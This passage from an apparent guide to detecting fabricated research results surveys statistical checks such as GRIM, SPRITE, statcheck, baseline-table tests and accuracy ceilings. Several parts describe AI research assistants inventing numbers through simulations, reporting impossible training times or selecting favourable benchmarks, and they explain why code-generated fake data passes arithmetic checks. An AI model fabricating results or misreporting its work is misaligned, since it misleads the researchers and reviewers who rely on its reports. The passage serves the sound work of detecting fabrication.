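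Undocumented exclusions can also make results look suspicious without showing what anybody intended. Gill describes a paper by the psychologist Elke Geraerts and colleagues whose results were too regular in much the same way. An outside committee found errors in data management but no proof of deliberate deception. Nobody could reconstruct how groups of 42, 39, 47 and 33 people had become four groups of exactly 30.

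### Choosing the test after seeing the data

Simonsohn tested the standard deviations because they had already struck him as odd. Almost any dataset looks odd in some respect, so a test chosen to fit the oddity will exaggerate its significance.

The case of Jens Förster, another social psychologist, led to a debate about this. His theory predicted low, medium and high scores in three groups. An anonymous report on 42 samples from three papers found that the medium group's score was nearly always almost exactly halfway between the other two, and put the odds of such regularity at one in 508 quintillion. The invented accuracy table is regular in a similar way, since each doubling of the data adds exactly four points. The report also noted that none of the 2,284 participants had dropped out or had missing data. Förster denied wrongdoing.

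The statistician Christian Hennig questioned the figure in the comments on a blog post about the case, Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* He pointed out that the calculation treats even spacing as a pattern the accusers had decided in advance to test, although they could have reacted to many other patterns. He and most of the other statisticians in the discussion still thought the data looked fishy.

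A rough correction is to multiply the probability by the number of patterns that would have seemed equally suspicious. With 100 such patterns, the probability in the Förster report would still be negligible, but the one for Sanna's paper would rise from 0.015% to as much as 1.5%, and the hot-sauce study alone would mean nothing. Nobody can really count these patterns, so it is better to test for the same pattern in other papers by the same authors, as Simonsohn did, because the reviewer has then decided what to look for before seeing the result.

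Screening many papers creates a similar problem. If someone ran one test with a 1.3% threshold on each of the 166 papers that FARS produced, about two would fail by chance even if all the data were real.

Later evidence strengthened the suspicion in the Förster case. The Dutch scientific integrity board found that the even spacing disappeared when it analysed men and women separately. Each set of scores varied in an ordinary way, but the deviations cancelled out when the two were combined, which is very hard to explain innocently.

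### Baseline tables in medical trials

A reviewer can specify a test for randomised medical trials in advance. These trials assign patients to groups by chance and usually publish a baseline table comparing the groups' age, weight, blood pressure and other characteristics before treatment. If the assignment was random, any differences in the table are due to chance. Someone who invents a trial may make the groups too similar, because a well-balanced table looks reassuring.

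In 2012, the anaesthetist John Carlisle used this idea to examine one researcher's trials, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (2026), Klang and Olsson applied a later version of the method to 568 trials from many areas of medicine. For each baseline variable, they used two or three methods to recalculate the p-value for the difference between the groups, and kept the result nearest the middle of the range. They subtracted each p-value from 1, so that a value near 0 meant very similar groups, and then combined the values for each trial.

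Stouffer's method combines the values by converting each to a z-score (its position on a standard bell curve), adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of how many there are. Suppose each of a trial's ten variables has a value of 0.2, meaning the groups are slightly more alike than usual. The z-score for 0.2 is −0.84, and ten of these combine to −8.4/√10, or −2.66. No single variable looks unusual, but chance would produce a combined score that low only 0.4% of the time.

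The calculation assumes that the variables are independent, and in medicine they rarely are. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, for instance, so two groups that happen to match on weight will probably be close on blood pressure too. If every pair of z-scores in the example had a correlation of 0.4, the correct divisor would be √46 instead of √10. The combined score would be −1.24, and a score at least that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

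Klang and Olsson found that 45 of the 568 trials (7.9%) had groups that were too similar by a standard that should flag 5%. When they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between all the variables, the share fell to 6.0%, and at 0.4 it was 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain nine of the 45. The excess of overly similar trials could therefore be largely an artefact. A stronger finding was that 18.3% of the trials had groups that were too different, a share that stayed above 5% at every correlation they tried.

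Gill's analysis of other data from Geraerts shows how much independence can matter in a single case. Combining eight results as if they were independent and normally distributed gave a probability of 0.0002. A permutation test, which reshuffles participants between groups and needs neither assumption, gave 0.01, which is fifty times higher but still low enough to make the pattern unusual.

Some baseline tables show very similar groups for reasons other than fabrication. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, screened 2,245 published trials with a program and looked at some of the most extreme results. One "trial" was actually a study that had matched its groups by age and sex. Another had labelled proportions as percentages, so values such as 0.4 (40%) looked close to zero. Some genuine trials also use assignment methods designed to keep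 the groups balanced.

Comparing a suspicious trial with real ones can allow for ordinary habits of rounding and reporting. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (2024) uses p-values from a large set of authentic trials as its reference instead of assuming that p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A similar reference for machine learning would need a large collection of repeated runs that somebody had already checked.

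### Too many successes

A paper can also be too clean because every experiment in it works. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. If five independent studies each have 60% power, the probability that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Five successes out of five are therefore a little surprising even if the paper's theory is true. The excess-success test estimates the power of each study from the reported results and calculates the probability of so many successes.

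Greg Francis, a psychologist, applied the test to a paper by Joan Ongchoco and colleagues with seven preregistered experiments (the researchers had filed their plans in advance). All seven had found that walking through a virtual doorway weakened the influence of an earlier number on people's estimates. Francis calculated a 1.1% probability of a pattern this consistent. Ongchoco's team replied that they had reported every preregistered study, and that such tests produce false alarms when critics choose their targets after seeing the results.

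Replication Index's *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* supports Francis with a direct test for too little variation. The test converts each result into a z-score. Sampling error alone should give the z-scores of independent studies a variance of at least 1, and real differences between the studies would increase it. The probability of the seven results varying so little by chance was 0.2%. However, Replication Index does not conclude that the findings are false or claim to know what caused the pattern.

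The main obstacle to using excess success as a sign of fabrication is publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. When Francis tested articles with several studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, about 82% had too many successes. Few of those articles can have been fabricated. The test may correctly show that the published record is incomplete, but it cannot pick out invented results in a field where nearly everyone leaves out failures.

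The same probably applies to machine learning, where papers often report that a new method beats the old one on every benchmark. Suppose the new method is truly one percentage point better on ten benchmarks, with accuracies near 80%, and that each method answers its own random set of 1,000 questions per benchmark. The standard error of each difference is about 1.8 points, so the new method will score higher on any given benchmark about 71% of the time, and on all ten only about 3% of the time. A win on all ten is reason to ask which other benchmarks the assistant tried, since the researchers may simply have chosen the ten where the method did best.

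### How much should repeated runs differ?

Machine-learning researchers often train the same model several times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it can determine the model's initial settings and the order of the training data. How much the runs' scores should vary depends heavily on whether all the runs are tested on the same questions.

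If every run gets a fresh sample of questions, sampling error sets a minimum for how much scores should be expected to vary. Each score in the invented accuracy table has a standard error of about two points from the choice of questions alone, so the difference between two runs has a standard error of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. Differences in training add to this.

If the runs share a test set, that minimum disappears. An unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores together, and two runs can differ only on questions that one answers correctly and the other does not. Call the number of such questions m. If each is equally likely to favour either run, independently of the others, the standard error of the difference is √m/n, where n is the total number of questions. For 400 questions and an accuracy near 80%, this gives:

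| How the two runs were made | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate test questions | At least 2.8 points |
| Same questions, different outcomes on 40 | 1.6 points |
| Same questions, different outcomes on 4 | 0.5 points |
| Same questions, same seed, fully repeatable code | 0 |

Nearly identical results can be real. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model with different seeds may change only a handful of its answers, and repeating a run with the same seed may change none. Larger test sets also reduce the variation between runs. With 10,000 questions and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is only 0.2 points even if each run gets new questions, so scores of 95.0, 95.1 and 95.2 are unremarkable.

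Studies of people have no equivalent of a fixed seed. Simonsohn (2013), in *"Just Posting It" works, leads to new retraction in Psychology*, describes two experiments in which 25 and then 24 different people estimated the size of a coin. The two lists of answers contained the same numbers, except that one had one fewer 5. The author suggested that an assistant had sorted the answers, but sorting doesn't change how often each number occurs. Two runs of one model on the same questions could easily match that closely, so a reviewer needs to know the seeds and the test questions before drawing a conclusion. If the paper claims independent runs but the code used a fixed seed, the scores may be real even though the claim about how stable they are is false.

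Simonsohn's hot-sauce test applies directly to the many machine-learning tables that give a standard deviation after each average. A standard deviation estimated from only three seeds is very rough. If the true value is 0.5 points, 95% of the reported values should fall between about 0.08 and 0.96. Each has only about a 15% chance of rounding to 0.5, so the chance that ten methods all show "± 0.5" is about one in 200 million.

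Nearly equal ± values can have an innocent explanation, however. Some researchers use ± for the standard error due to the test questions, which barely changes between methods of similar accuracy. With 5,000 questions, it is 0.57 points at 80% accuracy and 0.50 at 85%. If a column reports this error, the values are correct and the only fault is the missing label.

Rounding can also make scores look too similar. For the first row of the invented table (72.00, 72.25 and 72.00), the shortcut formula gives a probability of about 0.4%. An exact count gives 0.8%, because scores on 400 questions can change only in steps of a quarter of a point. If the assistant had rounded the scores to whole percentages, three genuine runs would fall within one point of each other in roughly one row out of eight, and the test would be of little use. Reviewers can avoid this problem by asking for the number of correct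 answers in each run.

All these checks work only if the forger gets the amount of chance variation wrong. People who make up numbers often do, as Fisher expected. An AI research assistant avoids that mistake if it writes a short simulation, because the random-number generator supplies plausible variation. The invented success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% came from such a simulation.

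## Which reported numbers are impossible or beyond a known limit?

Some reported numbers are arithmetically impossible. A reviewer can often find them with a calculator and the paper, because the sample size limits the values that a mean, standard deviation or accuracy can take. Other numbers are arithmetically possible but higher than the quality of the data or the speed of the hardware allows.

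### Means that no data could produce

Suppose 20 people answer a question on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.48. The answers should then total about 3.48 × 20 = 69.6, but whole numbers can't add up to 69.6. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so the reported mean is impossible.

Brown and Heathers (2017) made this a general check in *The GRIM Test*. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". A mean M reported to two decimals could be any value from M − 0.005 up to M + 0.005 before rounding. Multiplying both limits by the sample size N gives the range for the total. If 20 people gave whole-number scores, their total must also be a whole number. A reported mean of 3.48 therefore fails, because the total would have to lie between 69.5 and 69.7.

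The range is N/100 wide, so the test catches less as N grows. A mean with made-up decimals has a 20% chance of passing with 20 people and an 80% chance with 80. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal mean passes. For means with D decimals, the test stops working once N reaches 10ᴰ. If each person's score is itself the average of several items, the relevant N is the number of people times the number of items, so with five items per score, the test stops working for two-decimal means at 20 people.

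Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 had more than one. It is hard to believe that half of the testable articles contained invented data, so most of the failures must have had other causes, such as typing errors or missing answers that changed the sample size.

Reviewers can also apply the test wrongly. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on scent and attraction. A critic treated each participant's score as a single whole-number rating and found several impossible means. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which enlarged the denominator and made some of those means possible. Ages cause similar false alarms when researchers record them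 in fractions of a year. Missing zeros also cause them, because a mean of 3.4 from 16 people is possible but 3.40 is not.

A mean can also look impossible because of how it was rounded. In a trial on the self-esteem of cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, one score was the sum of eight yes-or-no items. The paper reported means of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which conventionally round to 5.68 and 5.78. Both reported means are therefore impossible under conventional rounding, but cutting off the third decimal would produce them. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values.

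### Standard deviations, whole datasets and p-values

Three related tools check other parts of a paper.

| Tool | What the reviewer supplies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| GRIMMER | Mean, standard deviation and sample size of whole-number data | Whether the standard deviation is possible |
| SPRITE | The same, plus the lowest and highest possible values | One or more datasets that would fit, if it finds any |
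| statcheck | The text of a paper | Recalculated p-values, with the mismatches flagged |

GRIMMER extends GRIM to standard deviations. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, computed the variances (squared standard deviations) of a vast number of small whole-number datasets and found that the possible values follow repeating patterns. Allard later reached the same kind of check with simple algebra. If the answers are whole numbers, their squares are too, and the definition of the standard deviation (SD) implies that

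sum of squares = (n − 1) × SD² + n × mean².

The right-hand side must therefore be a whole number, allowing for rounding. It must also be odd if the plain total is odd and even if the total is even, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even.

Allard's example comes from a published study of eating, in which 18 people's ratings of how guilty they felt about the amount they ate had a mean of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 2.47. The mean passes GRIM because a total of 62 divided by 18 rounds to 3.44. A standard deviation between 2.465 and 2.475 puts the sum of the squared ratings between 316.9 and 317.7, so it must be 317, the only whole number in that range. But whole numbers and their squares always have totals that are both odd or both even, so no set of 18 ratings can total 62 and have squares that total 317. Allard also tried about 11 million combinations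 of mean, standard deviation and sample size, for samples of 5 to 50 people. GRIM ruled out 76% of them, and the extra check ruled out another 12%, or half of what was left.

SPRITE reconstructs data that could have produced the published figures, which helps because researchers often don't share the originals. Heathers, Anaya and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, mention that two of them once requested 21 datasets and received nine. SPRITE starts from random values with the right mean. It then repeatedly raises one value and lowers another by the same amount, keeping the mean fixed, until the standard deviation matches. A reviewer can then judge whether the reconstructed data look like something real people would produce.

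In one study of school lunches, 45 children took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. The means had only one decimal, so GRIM was no help. SPRITE found no solution until the largest value reached 41 carrots, and even then nearly every child had to take either none or the maximum. The authors later issued a correction that changed "carrots" to "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, which makes such helpings believable. The figures were odd because of a missing word. (The paper had several other problems, and the journal eventually retracted it.)

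The search does not cover every possibility, so a failure to find a solution proves little. In the carrot example, for instance, a maximum of 40 would also have worked. If 20 children take 40 carrots each, three take 38, 30 and 5, and the other 22 take none, the mean is 19.4 and the standard deviation 19.9. Heathers and colleagues recommend confirming such failures with CORVIDS, a program that finds every solution but is much slower on large samples.

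Two sentences in a paper are sometimes enough to show that a reported number is impossible. A study of comfort food reported that men gave steak an average rating of 3.2 on a five-point scale, and that 77% of them rated it 4 or 5. If 77% chose 4 and the rest chose 1, the average would be about 3.3. That is the lowest average possible, so at least one of the two reported numbers must be wrong.

The last tool, statcheck, recalculates a p-value from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, then compares it with the reported p-value. It allows for rounding. For instance, a t-statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, but statcheck accepts a reported "p < 0.05" because the unrounded statistic could be as high as 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498.

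Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found readable test results in 16,695. Half of these contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and in one in eight, an inconsistency changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, the program read only 67.5% of the results, mainly because it skips most tables and any result that departs from the standard psychology format. It also wrongly flagged 11 p-values that the authors had adjusted for multiple tests. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, puts its overall accuracy in flagging inconsistencies at 96.2% to 99.9%.

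### Impossible accuracies

A model's accuracy is also an average of whole numbers, since each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An accuracy of 87.1% on 150 test items is impossible, because 130 correct answers give 86.7% and 131 give 87.3%. Only 151 scores are possible with 150 items, so about 85% of made-up percentages with one decimal would be impossible. With 1,000 items or more, every percentage with one decimal is possible, so this check can't rule any out.

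As with GRIM, the reviewer needs the right denominator. If 87.1% is the average of three runs on the same 150 items, the denominator is 450, and 392 correct answers out of 450 do give 87.1%. The invented accuracy table passes this check because every entry is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points.

Papers on yes-or-no classifiers usually report several scores, and each score limits what the others can be. Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, use the example of a test set with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. The reported recall is 0.81, which means the model found 81 of the positive items and missed 19. The reported accuracy of 0.8464 means 931 answers were correct. Of these, 850 must be negatives, which leaves 150 false alarms. The F1 score should then be 2 × 81/(2 × 81 + 19 + 150) = 0.4894, which matches the reported value. If the reported accuracy were 0.8473 instead, 932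 answers would be correct. That is possible on its own, but F1 would have to be 0.4909, so the three reported scores could not all be right.

The mlscorecheck program automates such checks for 20 common scores. A reviewer enters the scores, their precision and a description of the experiment, and the program reports whether any set of right and wrong answers could have produced those scores. The check is exact, not statistical, so any inconsistency it finds is certain if the description is correct.

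A paper's description of how it calculated a score can easily be wrong. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, describe a check of 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside it. Those pixels are easy to classify, so counting them raises the accuracy, but many papers did not say whether they had counted them. About 30% of the scores were inconsistent with both ways of counting. Each of the rest was consistent with exactly one, so researchers had been ranking their methods by scores that were not comparable.

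Impossible scores were common before AI research assistants existed. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Of 2,456 results, 262 (10.7%), from 16 of the papers, were inconsistent. Another 29% of the results could not be checked because the papers gave too little information. According to *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026), one set of papers failed an earlier check of this kind because of a typing error, which the researchers who wrote them confirmed. An impossible accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject the number, but only weak evidence that somebody made it up.

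### Ceilings on accuracy, correlation and speed

The most obvious limit on a score is the end of its scale, but at least one AI-written paper reported a score in the millions on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviewers have to do a little calculation to find other limits.

Mislabelled test items put a ceiling on accuracy, as in the invented table and in Luo and colleagues' test of AI research systems. If a share q of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, and a model gives the true answer to a share a of the questions, its expected accuracy is a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, because it agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. With 20% of the labels wrong, a model that gives the true answer 95% of the time will score 77%, and a perfect one will score 80%, or 1 − q.

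A model can sometimes score above this ceiling, however. A small test set may, by luck, contain fewer wrong labels than average. More importantly, the ceiling assumes that the labelling errors have no pattern. If the people who labelled the data always mistook one kind of tumour for another, a model trained on their labels could learn the same mistake and score above 1 − q. A reviewer should therefore find out what kind of errors the audit found as well as how many.

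Correlations have a ceiling because measurements contain random error. Classical test theory, as Trafimow (2014) explains in *Estimating true standard deviations*, treats an observed score as a true score plus error. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences. Random errors in two measures add to the variation in each but do not make them rise and fall together, so they weaken the correlation:

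observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because their true correlation cannot exceed 1. For example, suppose an AI research assistant compares an automatic essay grader with human ratings. If the grader has a reliability of 0.9 and the human ratings 0.6, the limit is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. A reported correlation of 0.9 on a large set of essays would need an explanation.

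The best-known use of this ceiling is in a 2009 brain-imaging paper by Vul, Harris and colleagues, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. Many of the studies they examined had reported correlations above 0.8 between personality scores and activity in some part of the brain. Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of the personality measures at about 0.8 and of the brain scans at about 0.7, which gives a ceiling of roughly 0.75.

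To find out how so many correlations had exceeded the ceiling, the researchers surveyed the scientists behind 55 articles. More than half said they had calculated a separate correlation for each voxel (a small cube of the brain image) and then reported the average correlation of only the voxels that passed a threshold. This guarantees a high average. With 16 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.74 to reach a significance level of 0.001, so every voxel that passes will be close to the ceiling or above it, even if the true correlation is much lower.

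Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied the same year in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that searching the whole brain with a strict threshold can validly establish that a correlation exists, and that the number reported afterwards merely describes what the search found. They accepted that selection biases the number upwards, but estimated from Vul's own data that the bias was only about 0.12. They also disputed the assumptions behind the ceiling, and presented simulations in which noise alone rarely produced large correlations at typical sample sizes.

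Both sides therefore agreed that the published correlations were too high, but disagreed about how much. Vul and colleagues were right to be suspicious, but they could not have identified the cause from the ceiling alone. They learned by asking the authors about their methods that the high correlations came from post-hoc selection of real measurements. The ceiling also applies to the correlation expected on average, so a single study of 16 people can exceed it by chance.

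Computing speed has a firmer limit. Dividing the number of operations a job needs by the maximum a processor can do per second gives the shortest possible running time. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of text. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take at least 33 hours on a chip that can do at most 10¹⁵ per second. If an assistant reports finishing in ten hours on one such chip, it must have trained a smaller model, used less data or made up the time.

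Code speed-ups have a similar limit. If one part of a program takes 60% of the running time, removing that part would make the program only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times faster. A reported fourfold speed-up from improving that part alone is therefore impossible.

### Data leakage

Data leakage is often the reason a model's score is too high to believe, and the leakage is usually an honest mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types in three groups. Researchers may fail to keep the test data separate from the training data. They may give the model information it should not have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Or they may test on data that don't match the claim, such as testing a model meant for new patients on more images of the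 patients it was trained on.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews by other researchers who had found such errors. In 2023 these reviews covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers, 156 of them from a single review of 171 law papers. The total can't be used as an error rate, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked and found a problem. It probably understates the number of affected papers, since most of the reviewers read the papers without examining the code.

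Reviewers cannot always detect leakage from the paper alone. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies in which complex models appeared to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Leakage had inflated the results, and after they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better. According to Princeton, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

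Published scores sometimes reveal leakage. Several research groups reported nearly perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative records. With so few positives, researchers often generate artificial ones that resemble the real records. This is legitimate within the training data, but if they do it before setting the test data aside, near-copies of the test records end up in the training set.

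One of these papers reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a recall of 91.39% and a specificity (the share of negative records classified correctly) of 97.33%. These were averages from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of distributing the positive and negative records over five parts, and none could produce those averages. When they assumed 244 positives, the number the paper gave after adding artificial records, they found a division that could. This fits the conclusion of another team, which reprogrammed the methods of 11 such papers and blamed the practice of adding artificial records before splitting the data.

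### False numbers that pass

All the arithmetic checks test whether some dataset could have produced the reported numbers, so invented data can pass them as well as real data can. If an assistant generates 20 whole-number answers at random and calculates their mean and standard deviation correctly, both will pass GRIM and GRIMMER, and SPRITE will find a dataset that matches them. If the assistant then runs a t-test on those answers, the p-value will pass statcheck. A forger could also use SPRITE to create raw data for a mean and standard deviation chosen in advance.

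The checks are therefore best at catching numbers that someone typed or altered by hand, but AI research assistants usually produce false numbers by running code. Only 0.4% of the fabrications that FABSCORE found involved mathematically impossible values. The simulated success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, for example, is mathematically possible.

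## How well do statistical tests separate fabricated from genuine data?

Most of the tests described so far became known because they helped expose fraud. Those successes don't show how often a test misses fabricated data or flags genuine data. To measure that, researchers need datasets they already know to be genuine or fabricated.

### Psychologists who invented data on request

*Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) describes two experiments in which a team tested this. The first used the anchoring effect, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The genuine data came from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories asked volunteers to estimate the same four quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. The team then invited 1,000 published psychologists to fabricate results for the same questions,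 and 39 did so.

Each participant filled in 32 means and standard deviations in a spreadsheet, which immediately showed whether the numbers supported the required findings: an effect of the anchor, no effect of sex and no interaction between the two. Participants could earn $30, with another $50 for the three whose fabrication was hardest to detect. They knew that the team would run statistical tests but not which ones.

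The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and are slower when the word spells a different colour. 28 researchers each invented data for 25 people, giving every person an average response time and a standard deviation for matching colours and for conflicting ones. The team compared these with 21 genuine datasets from a later Many Labs project.

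It scored each check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the check ranks a randomly chosen fabricated dataset as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A check that scores below 0.5 tends to rank genuine datasets as more suspicious than fabricated ones.

| Check | Anchoring | Stroop |
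|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations too similar | 0.76–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Main effect too large | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Unusual correlations between variables | – | 0.55–0.84 |
| Too many high p-values | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| First digits | – | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| Several checks combined | 0.58–0.68 | 0.96 |

The p-value check tested whether groups were too similar where no effect was expected, like the check on baseline tables in medical trials. It failed because the participants fabricated convincing null effects. For the sex difference, which was supposed to be absent, it flagged 12 of the 39 fabricated datasets and 6 of the 36 genuine ones. For the interaction, it flagged 11 fabricated datasets and 8 genuine ones.

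The first-digit check rests on the Newcomb-Benford law. *Tools of the data detective* (2025), a review of such methods, gives the expected share of numbers beginning with the digit a as log₁₀(1 + 1/a), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The law suits quantities that range widely, such as town populations, but response times for naming a colour have a narrow range and rarely exceed two seconds. Genuine average response times therefore deviated from the law, even more clearly than invented ones did, and the check flagged all 49 datasets. The last digits, which should be spread evenly, were about as even in the invented data as in the genuine data.

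### Why the effects were too large

An effect size measures a difference relative to the variation around it, so someone who invents data with too little variation will get too large an effect. Suppose the 25 people in a Stroop study are on average 100 milliseconds slower when the colours conflict. If that slowdown has a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds between people, the t-statistic is 100/(150/√25), or 3.3. Hartgerink's team expressed effects as a correlation, which for 25 people is r = √(t²/(t² + 24)). This gives 0.56. With a standard deviation of only 50 milliseconds, t is 10 and r is 0.90. Both results are statistically significant, so someone fabricating data only to get a significant result may not notice that the second is implausible.

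In the anchoring data, the median invented effect was 0.89 and the median genuine effect was 0.66. For each of the four questions, 54% to 67% of the invented effects were larger than the largest of the 36 genuine ones. Only 3 of the 28 invented Stroop effects fell within the genuine range. Participants also invented standard deviations for individual people's response times that were smaller on average than real ones and varied less.

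Correlations are also hard to fabricate. People who respond slowly usually vary more from one trial to the next, and someone inventing data has to know roughly how strong that relationship is and maintain it across 25 rows while also getting the averages right. These correlations were fairly similar across the genuine datasets but scattered across the invented ones. The correlation between each person's average and standard deviation separated the two kinds of data well (0.82 and 0.83), but the correlation between the standard deviations in the two conditions was almost useless (0.55).

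An AI research assistant that fabricates data usually does so by running code, so it matters whether data fabricated with a random-number generator was harder to detect. The evidence is mixed. In the anchoring experiment, the effect-size check had an average AUROC of 0.60 for the 11 participants who used a generator and 0.80 for the 28 who didn't. In the Stroop experiment, the check worked equally well for both groups. Participants chose their own method, so the groups may also have differed in skill.

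### Good rankings, bad thresholds

A statistical check can rank datasets well and still be useless at the usual 5% threshold. The variance check on the Stroop data perfectly separated genuine from fabricated datasets, but all 49 had p-values of 0.006 or less, so a reviewer who had only one of them and applied that threshold would have called it fabricated even if it was genuine. The ranking was useful only because the team had genuine data for comparison.

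In the anchoring experiment, the results of the variance check depended heavily on its assumptions. The check that the team had planned in advance treated the standard deviations from all four questions as if they came from the same population, although the answers were in units as different as miles and babies born per day. One version of this check flagged none of the 75 datasets, and another flagged all of them. After the team grouped the standard deviations by question and anchor, the check caught 9 of the 39 fabricated datasets (23%) at a threshold of 1% and flagged none of the 36 genuine ones. With so few genuine datasets, that result is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 8%. The team also chose this grouping after seeing the first results, and it had not planned the effect-size checks in advance either.

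Combining checks did not reliably help. The planned combination for the anchoring data flagged 19 of the 39 fabricated datasets but also 16 of the 36 genuine ones, because it included checks that did not work.

The team's working paper, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), argues against applying such tests widely and automatically. Invented data may be irregular in one respect and normal in another, so passing a test doesn't prove that data are genuine, and genuine data can fail if the test's assumptions are wrong. Because fabrication is uncommon, even an accurate test would flag many honest papers. Hartgerink recommends comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic, preferably from large replication projects. The ordinary literature is a poor reference because publication bias inflates effects much as fabrication does. Hartgerink would still use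 very large effects as a first screen, if a second researcher then examined the study without knowing the screening result.

### Retracted papers and their neighbours

Volunteers who invent data for a gift card may do it differently from researchers who do it to advance their careers. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, instead compared 70 psychology articles that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 control articles, mostly from the same journals and years and with similar methods.

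| Check | Retracted articles | Control articles |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Articles with too many high p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Means that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation pairs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| p-values with a minor error | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| p-values with an error that changed the conclusion | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Only Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, usefully separated the retracted articles from their controls. Crone had enough data to compare 36 of the retracted articles individually with their controls, and 19 of them (53%) had significantly larger effects. But Crone did not test the control articles against one another in the same way, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

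The arithmetic checks did little better than chance, and the retracted articles had fewer incorrect p-values. Crone suggests that fabricators may take extra care to avoid attracting attention. They may also have calculated everything correctly from invented data. The GRIM results are less certain, because many articles didn't give the size of each group and Crone had to estimate it from the total. The sample is also narrow, since most of the retracted articles came from social psychology or related fields, which Crone attributes partly to one prolific fabricator, Diederik Stapel.

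### Data made by language models

The best-known early test of a language model's ability to fabricate data dates from 2023. AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) describes how eye researchers used GPT-4, with a tool that let it run code, to invent a clinical trial of two surgical procedures. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the invented patients were 160 men and 140 women with keratoconus, a disease of the cornea, and the data made one type of corneal transplant appear to work better than the other. A real trial of 77 people in 2010 had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery.

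The trade magazine Medical Technology reports that the journal *Nature* asked two researchers, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the dataset for authenticity. They found that many participants' recorded sex did not match the one their first name would suggest. Measurements taken before and after surgery were uncorrelated, both for vision and for an eye-imaging test. In a real trial, people who see poorly before an operation tend to see less well than others afterwards too. GPT-4 had produced the requested difference between the treatments, but not every row described a believable patient.

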